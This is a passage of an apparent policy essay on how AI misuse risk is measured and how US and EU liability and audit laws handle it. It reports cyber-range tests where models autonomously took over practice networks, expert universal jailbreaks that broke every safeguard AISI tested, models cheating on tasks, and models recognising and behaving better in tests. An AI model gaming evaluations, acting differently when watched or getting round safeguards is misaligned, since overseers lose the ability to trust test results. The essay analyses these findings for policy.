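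Results on written and computer-based tasks were very different, even in 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study was small. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 with a scientific or technical background did programming tasks, some with AI and the rest without. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI found in December 2025 that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. AISI also said that novices in its internal studies had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, which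 does not fit well with the trial's results.

A plaintiff could therefore cite a respectable study showing that AI makes beginners four or five times better at planning, while a defendant could cite an equally respectable one showing that it barely helps them carry out the plan. Both findings can be true, so a court would have to decide which stage was the obstacle for the person who caused the harm. None of these studies tested trained biologists who lacked one piece of specialist knowledge, and such people might gain more from AI than any of the novices did.

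Uplift also depends on what the AI is compared with. All three studies compared it with the internet alone, but someone deciding whether to misuse a new model in late 2026 could use last year's models instead. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, compared a newer and an older Anthropic model in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned people to one of the two models and gave them all the same programming task. People with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had nothing to do with weapons, but the same design could show how much a particular release adds to what is already available, which is closer to what a court has to decide than whether AI in general is dangerous.

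### Hacking: attacks on practice networks

Hacking is easier to test than biology because a practice network can closely resemble a real one. AISI builds simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, and counts how often a model takes one over. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier frontier models. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking puzzles.

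The first range that Mythos Preview solved was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* gives the model's success rate as 3 in 10 at first and 6 in 10 for a later version. The later version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI cautioned that these were small networks without active defences and that the model started with access to them. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* explains that in April the model could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself.

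AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time.

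GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which supports a fairly firm conclusion about this one network. If its true success rate were below 78 per cent, twelve successes in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. In 2024 Ball asked for AI tests as definite as the federal test for brakes. A result like this comes close because it shows what the model did under stated conditions, though it covers only one network, which AISI built.

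The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and one of the standard Windows protections was off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that a setup mistake also let the models reach internal systems directly. But AISI thought a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. It did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

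The practice-network test does not give a probability of harm, because a real attacker would have to get access to a model without working safeguards, find a way into the network, and avoid any staff who were watching. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the results are not proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. He also thinks the practice network may have been more secure than many real ones. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so the cost would deter few attackers.

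In September 2026, before the test, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as the first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. The 2025 version of that framework reserved the level for models that could, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI gave the models in Zero Energy a goal and no hints, and CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the institute thought their behaviour supported OpenAI's classification. The OpenAI and AISI evaluations, made within three months of each other, therefore agreed on a capability that no model was known to have a year before.

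AISI's failed prediction matters as much as the test result. AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026, but models still improved faster than it predicted. A legislature that held out for reliable forecasts of model capabilities would wait a long time. Courts do not need forecasts in the same way, because they ask what a developer knew or should have known about a model it had already built and could test.

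### Why a low score is weak evidence

Both Astra models passed the test. A pass is more informative than a failure, because a failure is reassuring only under certain assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists them. The testers must have thought of every route to serious harm, chosen a practice task that any model capable of the real task could also pass, and got the model's best performance on it. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer could perhaps justify these assumptions for misuse, with enough expert help, but they see no way yet to justify them for a model that pursues harm on its own.

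Rather than wait, they want developers to publish these assumptions for outside experts to check, and they would halt development if the reasons for them were inadequate. That would be a severe form of pre-harm enforcement, and it could stop most frontier development because they also think many of the assumptions can't be justified at present. The list also has a milder use in court, where a jury could read a company's reasons for trusting its own tests and decide whether they were sensible, without first resolving the scientific questions.

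The scoring method can greatly change a result. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. A standard could require one scoring method, which would make companies' results comparable but would not show which method better predicts misuse. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but finding an unintended way around a problem is useful to a hacker.

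Models can also recognize when they are being tested. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes mentioned being tested during its safety evaluations. A model that behaves better in what appears to be a test will look safer than it is. This is a bigger problem for tests of a model's own conduct than for Zero Energy, where testers gave the model a goal and it tried to achieve it.

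Some test questions are faulty. OpenAI found in February 2026 that at least 59 per cent of the 138 difficult problems it audited from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, rejected correct solutions. Such faults make a model look less capable than it is. The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis found a similar fault in the scoring of the laboratory trial, though there it hid why people had failed. Auditors can find these errors only if they can see the questions and raw results, which companies often keep secret so that models do not learn the answers.

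Test scores also carry ordinary statistical uncertainty. NIST now asks testers to distinguish a model's score on a fixed set of questions from its likely score on other questions of the same kind (Jamison 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 dangerous requests. Its score on those requests is exactly 90 per cent. If they are a random sample of similar requests, its true refusal rate is probably between 84 and 96 per cent. But criminals don't choose requests at random. They keep trying until one works, so neither figure is a good measure of how well the safeguard would hold against them.

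### Testing whether safeguards hold

AISI gets around that problem by measuring how long its experts need to break a safeguard by finding a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement of December 2025, says the time needed rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, an improvement of about 40 times.

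AISI found that safeguards varied widely between companies, usually because some companies had put in more effort than others. A plaintiff could show in court that the defendant's safeguard failed in minutes while a competitor's lasted for hours, without anyone having to agree on how many hours are enough. The competitor's safeguard also gives some idea of what the precaution would have cost, which is one of the terms in the Hand formula.

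But AISI broke every system it tested. The time an expert needs to break a system is also a poor measure of the harm that follows, because one person can find a jailbreak and post it online for thousands of others. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 per cent of the participants who used AI reported little difficulty getting the kind of information that could help with weapons, and most of those who used AI were not trying to jailbreak it.

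Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing, and so can anyone who downloads an open model. A test with the safeguards switched off is the right one for these cases. A result such as Zero Energy's therefore describes a stolen or published model better than it describes the version that paying customers use. AISI thinks open models may reach hacking abilities like those of the two Astra models in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*.

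### Theft of model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024, is the best-known yardstick for theft risk. It defines five levels of security according to which attackers each should stop. The first should stop amateurs, the second professionals looking for an easy target, and the third organised criminal groups and disloyal employees. The fourth should withstand the routine operations of the most capable states, and the fifth those states' highest-priority operations. RAND recommends measures for each level, such as limiting who can copy the weights and how much data can be sent off-site.

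Companies have begun to describe their security in similar terms. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced protections against theft by criminal groups and most other attackers, but did not claim it could stop the most capable states. These protections roughly match RAND's third level. Google DeepMind refers to RAND's levels in its safety framework when it recommends how closely to guard models with particular abilities.

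Inspectors can check many of these measures without evaluating the model, and can hire a team to try to break in. But they can't certify that the weights are secure, because a team's failure to steal them in a month doesn't show that a foreign intelligence service would fail in a year. The levels also describe attackers' abilities at a particular time, and models like the two Astras may give a criminal group abilities that only states used to have. The National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat any assessment of hacking risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

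Too little is publicly known about model theft to estimate its probability. Meta's first LLaMA model spread across the internet in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its own model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Training on outputs copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. Neither case involved a thief breaking into a developer's servers. Such a theft might also go unnoticed, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place.

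Outsiders mostly have to rely on what a company says about its security and test results. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI systems still depend on evaluations by the company itself or by assessors it has chosen, and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund the assessors. A victim's lawyers can demand internal security records once a lawsuit is under way, but a customer or neighbour has no such power beforehand.

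### Which standards exist

NIST has published a lot since Lofgren complained in August 2024 that developers had no standardised evaluations, but most of it is still in draft. Its guidance on misuse reached a second draft in January 2025. A draft on automated tests followed a year later, with comments open until March 2026. Smith (2026) wrote of this draft in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that consistent standards for producing valid and repeatable results were "still in their infancy", nearly the same words Lofgren had used about AI safety science eighteen months earlier.

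The most important document for this argument is NIST's first public draft on measuring uplift, released on 24 November 2026 and open for comment until 22 February 2027. NIST's announcement is titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Making liability wait for an official American method of measuring uplift would delay it until 2027 at the earliest, and best practices for running a test are not the same as a standard for passing it.

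A NIST draft on security for data centres that train and run AI models was open for comment until September 2026. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* explains that the draft is voluntary, but that earlier NIST security documents have become requirements for government contractors. The same may happen with this one. The draft divides responsibility between the owner of the model, the operator of the data centre and its other users, which could matter in a lawsuit over stolen weights. It emphasises the operator's duties more, so a developer that rents its computers might try to blame the operator.

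NIST has other work in progress that is less directly useful. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) describes a testing programme that will start with quantum science, genomics and public safety. The agency also plans guidance on responding to AI incidents, which may cover misuse and AI agents acting outside their assigned tasks, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Good incident records would help with the hardest part of measurement, because estimates of harm must start from how often harm occurs.

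The American government also tests models itself, through a part of NIST called CAISI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, often of models with reduced safeguards and sometimes before their release. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow some testing in classified settings. Officials may therefore know more about a model's dangers than a court could hear, and secret results can't serve as a standard because others can't check them.

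International standards are complete in some areas, but they mostly describe how a company should organise its work. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI, and auditors can certify a company against it. The company must have a process for assessing risks, but the standard does not specify how to test whether a model helps with a biological weapon. A certificate would therefore be some evidence that a developer was well organised, but would not show that a particular release was safe.

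The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to what developers of frontier models need. Its safety and security chapter calls for companies to evaluate their models for named risks, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and to state which attackers their security is meant to stop. Companies must also decide in advance how much risk they will accept and explain why. Because the Code does not set that threshold, an outsider can check whether a company followed its own rule but not whether the rule was strict enough.

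If "standard" means a written procedure for running an evaluation, several will probably exist within a year or two. No organization has come close to publishing a number that separates acceptable models from unacceptable ones. Setting that number would require the still-missing estimate of harm, as well as a judgement about how much risk the public should bear, which better measurement cannot provide.

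### Developers already act on these results

Developers have acted on their own tests without waiting for official standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little training to make biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Scores on a test of laboratory troubleshooting influenced such decisions. Leading virologists averaged 22 per cent on their portions of that test, while the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent. In 2026 Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, and OpenAI gave the public versions of its Astra models guardrails against cyberattacks.

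These decisions weaken the claim that nobody can yet measure misuse risk well enough to act on it. Each company compared a result with a threshold it had written in advance, and gave up some revenue or convenience as a consequence. If the results are good enough for a company to decide what to sell, they probably have some value as evidence of what the company knew.

Companies' decisions to add precautions based on test results are weaker evidence that a court could rely on those results. "We can no longer rule it out" is a cautious standard, and a company can act on it with thin evidence because the company bears the burden if the precautions prove unnecessary. A score that justifies adding a filter may fall well short of proving that the developer was careless or that carelessness caused the harm. It would be easier to make a case against a company that released a model without the precautions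 it had promised, after its own tests showed that the model had crossed its own threshold.

Negligence law already gives developers a reason to leave risks unexamined, and relying on companies' thresholds in this way would strengthen it. A developer that set no threshold, or a very high one, would have less to explain in court than one that set a strict threshold and missed it. A court could reduce this incentive by treating the lack of serious testing as careless in itself, since the trials and practice networks of 2026 show that such testing is possible.

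Similar scores also don't settle which precautions are reasonable. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched a programme of more than $100 million to help secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the case made by sceptics, who pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. Other companies with similar results may have done too little if Anthropic's response was reasonable care, but their lighter precautions may have been enough if it was partly publicity. Besides the scores, a court would have to consider what each company had found in its own tests and what its safeguards could stop.

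## Laws of 2025 and 2026: disclosure, audits and protection for following standards

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, American states mostly gave up on writing a legal test of how safe a frontier model must be. California, New York and Illinois instead passed laws that require the largest developers to publish their safety practices. California also considered protecting certified developers from lawsuits, but legislators removed nearly all of this protection before the bill passed. The European Union's revised rules on defective products make software companies liable without proof of carelessness, but excuse a company if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

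### California's disclosure law

The working group that Newsom set up after the veto published its report in June 2025. Its members did not want legislators to wait for a disaster to prove the danger, and observed that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. But they thought the public knew too little about what developers were doing, so they recommended measures that would produce evidence, such as public disclosure, outside risk assessment, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

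SB 53, Wiener's next bill, put much of this into law. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators that the bill did not prescribe particular standards for safety plans. Developers only had to explain whether and how they dealt with catastrophic risk. Newsom signed the bill that September.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside testers, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. It must also explain how the company takes account of national and international standards.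 Each company sets these policies itself, so the law could take effect in January 2026 while most of those standards were still drafts.

A company that breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or makes a misleading statement about it can owe up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for this penalty. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before the bill passed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law gives victims no new right to sue, but states that it does not limit rights they already have.

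The penalty is small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty would not deter a developer from leaving out the $20 million safeguards in the earlier example, even if its framework had promised them. The broken promise could cost it far more in a negligence case, where the victim's lawyers could show the jury what the company had said a careful developer would do. The legislature also found that major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", and a plaintiff could quote that finding against a company that had no framework.

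This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague, for example by promising only to "consider" a test score. SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Customers, journalists and competitors can then at least see what the company weakened.

The final text's definition of catastrophic risk excludes cyberattacks in which a criminal directs a model step by step, even though hacking is the ability that testers can now measure best. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The July version had also included assisting in a cyberattack. Help with a biological or chemical weapon counts if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

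SB 53 is also weaker on theft than SB 1047, which would have made developers report any theft of a covered model's weights within 72 hours. Under SB 53, a theft is reportable only once it results in death or bodily injury, and the company then has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if it finds an imminent danger to life. A thief may have had the weights for a year before anyone is hurt. A developer can establish that someone has copied a model's weights without testing the model's abilities, so the immaturity of evaluations cannot justify the weaker rule.

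Legislators made one concession to the argument for waiting. The July version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030, to give what the committee called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The final law dropped that requirement and instead requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors.

### Ball's bargain and Freedman's case for it

In April 2025 Dean Ball proposed a way to get standards without waiting for NIST or a legislature to write them. A government commission would license private bodies with technical expertise and independence from the industry. Each body would publish safety standards and audit the developers that chose to join. A certified developer could not be sued in tort when someone else misused its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The certifier could withdraw a developer's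 certificate for breaking the standards, and the commission could withdraw the certifier's licence for negligent supervision.

Ball argued a year earlier that people knew too little about AI models to write good standards. His bargain partly addresses that problem, because several private bodies could try different tests and revise them much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Developers would also have a strong reason to take part. But the bargain protects a developer as soon as it is certified, so the safety of the arrangement depends on the first standards being good enough to replace lawsuits.

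Andrew Freedman of Fathom argued that certification would provide certainty. A certificate would record an expert's judgement before any accident, so a jury would not have to reconstruct that judgement years later. Fathom's proposed "heightened" standard of care would also give the public more precautions than negligence law requires, in exchange for some of its legal claims. This is fair if the certifier can tell which precautions work and refuses to certify companies that lack them.

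SB 813, a California bill that Fathom sponsored and State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote, offered a broader liability shield than Ball's. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analysed the March 2025 version, under which a certificate in force at the time of the injury would have defeated any claim for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. This would have protected the developer and businesses using the model, even if they were reckless, and covered accidents as well as misuse.

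The committee gave the example of a taxi company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious faults, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the taxi company nor the developer. The shield would also have given the taxi company a reason not to look hard for faults, since a fault it never found could not be evidence of intentional harm.

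The committee mainly objected that immunity would leave a certified developer little financial reason to look for new risks or to do more than the certificate required. It also warned that certifiers competing for customers might lower their standards. Suppose one certifier spends six months testing a model and charges $1 million, while another reviews the paperwork in two weeks for $200,000. If both certificates block the same lawsuits, a company that wants protection will be tempted to choose the second. The state could eventually remove the lax certifier, but people injured in the meantime would have lost their claims. Under the March version, the Attorney General could not change a certifier's plan, and the certifiers would have audited their own independence.

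Fathom had an interest in the outcome. It told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify as certifiers. That doesn't make its argument wrong, and an organisation with expertise would naturally want to use that expertise. But a bill that gives a few private bodies the power to cancel other people's legal claims needs better checks than this one contained.

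The California Senate Judiciary Committee also quoted the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs. They pointed out that a company can already show a court that it followed a standard. That evidence should help the company if the standard was adequate, and the court can say so if it wasn't. This is the best reply to Freedman, though it doesn't give developers the certainty he wanted them to have.

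### What survived of the protection in SB 813

McNerney weakened the protection in stages, and in the version of the bill that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, an audit is one piece of evidence.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect on a lawsuit over an injury |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A certificate defeats the claim unless the misconduct was intentional |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | The court presumes that a certified developer took due care, but contrary evidence can overcome the presumption |
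| January 2026 | No presumption |
| Final law, September 2026 | An audit under an identified standard is relevant but does not decide the case |

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the presumption was dropped when McNerney rebuilt the bill around a state commission. The commission was later dropped too, and its work went to the Government Operations Agency. The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), says that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, and that failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself create liability.

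The original immunity was therefore dropped. The remaining provision is close to ordinary negligence law, which already lets a company use its compliance with a standard as evidence of care. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though it says the clause is unclear. The clause could also hurt the company, because it refers only to whether an audit took place, not to whether the company passed. A plaintiff could show, for example, that an auditor had reported the fault six months before the accident.

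Under SB 813, the agency must publish criteria for choosing "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. The agency must consider existing standards and bring together safety experts and engineers from competing companies to identify more. Applicants must say which benchmarks and methods they would use, so California is assessing auditors' competence before it settles what they should test.

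Its companion, AB 1405, requires auditors to register with the state if they check whether a company's controls for an AI system meet state law. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct such audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor must stay independent of the company it audits and may not seek a job there during the audit. The agency can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules and refer the matter to the Attorney General.

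Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued an order that moved the deadline for the criteria from January 2028 to May 2027, and the opening of the register from 2029 to 2027. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether verification organisations should work inside developers' offices, and whether the state should verify a way to switch off frontier models. By setting deadlines for the people who must write the standards, California's legislature did more than Congress did when it repeatedly extended the learning period for passenger spaceflight.

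Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the two bills because they would create a Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. The alliance's worry about incompatible state rules is reasonable, since a developer sells the same model everywhere. OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

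But opponents of compulsory audits had already cited the lack of standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which CalChamber and three technology associations called the supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They complained of too few resources and a lack of procedures and rules of professional conduct. The committee concluded that these gaps, more than any lack of interest, had kept audit requirements out of Californian law. Legislators had removed such requirements from bills on frontier models, health care and companion chatbots.

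If audits must wait for standards, someone has to produce the standards, but industry groups then opposed a state body that would do so. CalChamber's objection to the June 2026 version had some force, because seven commissioners could not master medicine, finance and cybersecurity at once, while established standards bodies can draw on thousands of experts over many years. The final law partly met that objection by replacing the commission with working groups and directing officials to follow existing standards where they can. A company that still thinks this is premature should be able to say who should produce the standards and by when.

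### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, banned the release of any frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 1047's opponents had most reason to fear this kind of rule, because a court would have had to judge the risk before any accident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislative leaders agreed to replace much of it with language like California's, and the final law does not include the ban.

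New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the version the legislature first passed. The act gives victims no right to sue. The amendments replaced a duty that depended on measuring risk with one that officials can mostly check by reading documents.

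Illinois went further by requiring an annual independent audit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's act, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It applies the same basic duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

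In Illinois, an auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, describes any material departures, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for checking whether a company's controls work, but not for deciding whether a model's help with virology is dangerous. An auditor can therefore find that a developer ran every test it promised and still not know whether the tests were any good.

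The audit would still catch a company that published a strict framework and ignored it, and its findings could later help a court decide what the company knew. The eighteen months between signing and the first audits also give auditors time to prepare. Waiting is easier to defend for audits than for liability because the law sets the duty and its start date, and nobody loses a claim for compensation in the meantime.

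| State law | Main duty | Start | How it deals with missing standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | January 2026 | The developer chooses its practices and explains how it uses existing standards |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | January 2027 | Follows California's approach |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same basic duties, plus an annual audit | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Auditors check compliance using general auditing standards |
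| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No duty on developers to be audited; auditors must register | Criteria and register in 2027; registration compulsory from January 2029 | Officials identify standards and choose expert auditors |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three disclosure laws as sharing a core template. A shared template should make compliance cheaper, and it weakens the complaint that developers face fifty conflicting sets of state rules. The laws may diverge again as states experiment with audits. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes TechNet, a trade association, on a proposal for verification organisations in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut.

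### Liability, protection and preemption in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act of September 2025 would let victims sue developers under product liability rules without waiting for a technical standard. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil claims when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals make mistakes with AI while serving clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing the model's design, testing and limits. The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

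The RISE Act does not depend on evaluation standards either, because the developer earns its protection by disclosing, not by passing a test. This protection is easy to administer but generous. If a company published accurate test results showing that its model often gives wrong doses for children, an injured child would have to sue the doctor. That may be fair if the doctor read the warning, but it is less fair if the developer could have corrected the fault cheaply. The act is also no model for handling misuse by criminals, who have no professional duties and rarely have insurance.

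Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could have a larger effect than either bill. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state rules on AI, including rules on civil liability. The ban exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology, so ordinary negligence claims would probably have survived. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal state statutes or state tort law.

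A ban on special state liability rules would not itself create national standards, which Congress would have to provide separately. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, propose a way to do this in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would have a federal centre write voluntary standards and license verification organisations. Large developers would have to hire one of these organisations twice a year to check their compliance and the adequacy of their safety frameworks. The centre could refer problems to the Attorney General for enforcement.

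An auditor judging "adequacy" would have to do more than the Illinois law requires, because a company can follow an inadequate plan perfectly. The auditor would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which no recognised body has yet done. If Congress adopts this draft, it will have to either make that decision itself or accept that auditors will make it in private, one company at a time.

### The European Union's state-of-the-art defence

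The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have kept each country's negligence rules but made claims against AI companies easier to prove, without requiring any new measure of risk. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the victim showed that the company had broken a relevant duty of care, and that the breach had probably influenced the system's output, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the output.

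The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement among governments and the European Parliament. Two months later, California's Senate Judiciary Committee, considering SB 813, quoted the scholars Guido Noto La Diega and Leonardo Bezerra, who, writing about the proposal, had said there could be no AI safety without AI liability. The withdrawal left differences between national negligence laws, but European victims still had legal grounds other than negligence.

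The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A person can claim for death, injury, damage to private property or loss of private data caused by a defective product, without having to prove that the maker was careless. Businesses cannot claim, and free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

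Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider the uses a maker could reasonably foresee, so a lack of AI standards does not prevent a claim, though it makes expectations harder to establish. To help claimants, the directive lets a court presume a defect if the company breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or withholds evidence the court has ordered it to disclose. The court can also relax the burden of proof if technical complexity makes the claimant's task excessively difficult and a defect is at least likely.

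Under the directive, if a defect in a model and a criminal's act together cause an injury, the developer remains liable to the victim for the whole loss. The victim must still prove that the model was defective, and a court might decide that people are not entitled to expect a model to resist every determined criminal. A developer that never put a model on the market has a defence, so if a thief stole an unreleased model and used it to harm people, the victims would have to rely on national negligence law.

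The state-of-the-art defence is the legal provision closest to the argument for waiting. A company escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the company put the product on the market or while it still controlled the product. Like those who want liability to wait, the drafters thought it unfair to hold a company liable for a defect nobody could have discovered.

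But the defence is much narrower than a general delay in liability. The company must prove it in each case, and its own ignorance is not enough. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), which concerned the same defence in the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of the industry's usual practice. An adviser to the court gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a regional journal in Manchuria, which a European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to find. It would be far more reasonable to expect an AI company to know about a jailbreak described at a major AI conference.

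The defence also covers only undiscoverable defects, so it does not extend to known risks that are hard to measure. An English court drew this distinction in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), under the older directive. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The suppliers knew that some blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. The court rejected the defence even for that part, because the risk was known.

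AI developers know that users can get round safeguards, and AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it tested. A developer that doesn't know how often criminals will succeed is in much the same position as the blood suppliers. It would have a better defence if a model did serious harm through a kind of weakness that no researcher had described. European judges do not have to follow the English decision, and some may be more lenient towards developers. But the wording of the defence concerns whether anyone could discover the defect, not whether anyone had agreed on how to test for it.

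The period of control matters for models that run on the developer's own servers. If a company releases a model in January, outside researchers publish a new way around its safeguards in June, and a criminal uses that method in September, the company can hardly rely on what was known in January, because it could have changed the model over the summer. Developers therefore have to meet a higher standard as knowledge improves, without a legislature having to declare the science mature.

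Governments can also disallow the defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so under the old directive, and the new one lets countries keep such rules or, within limits, introduce them for particular kinds of product. A country could therefore try to make AI companies pay for harm from unknown dangers, if it could show that the rule was proportionate and served the public interest.

### Amodei's proposal to block releases

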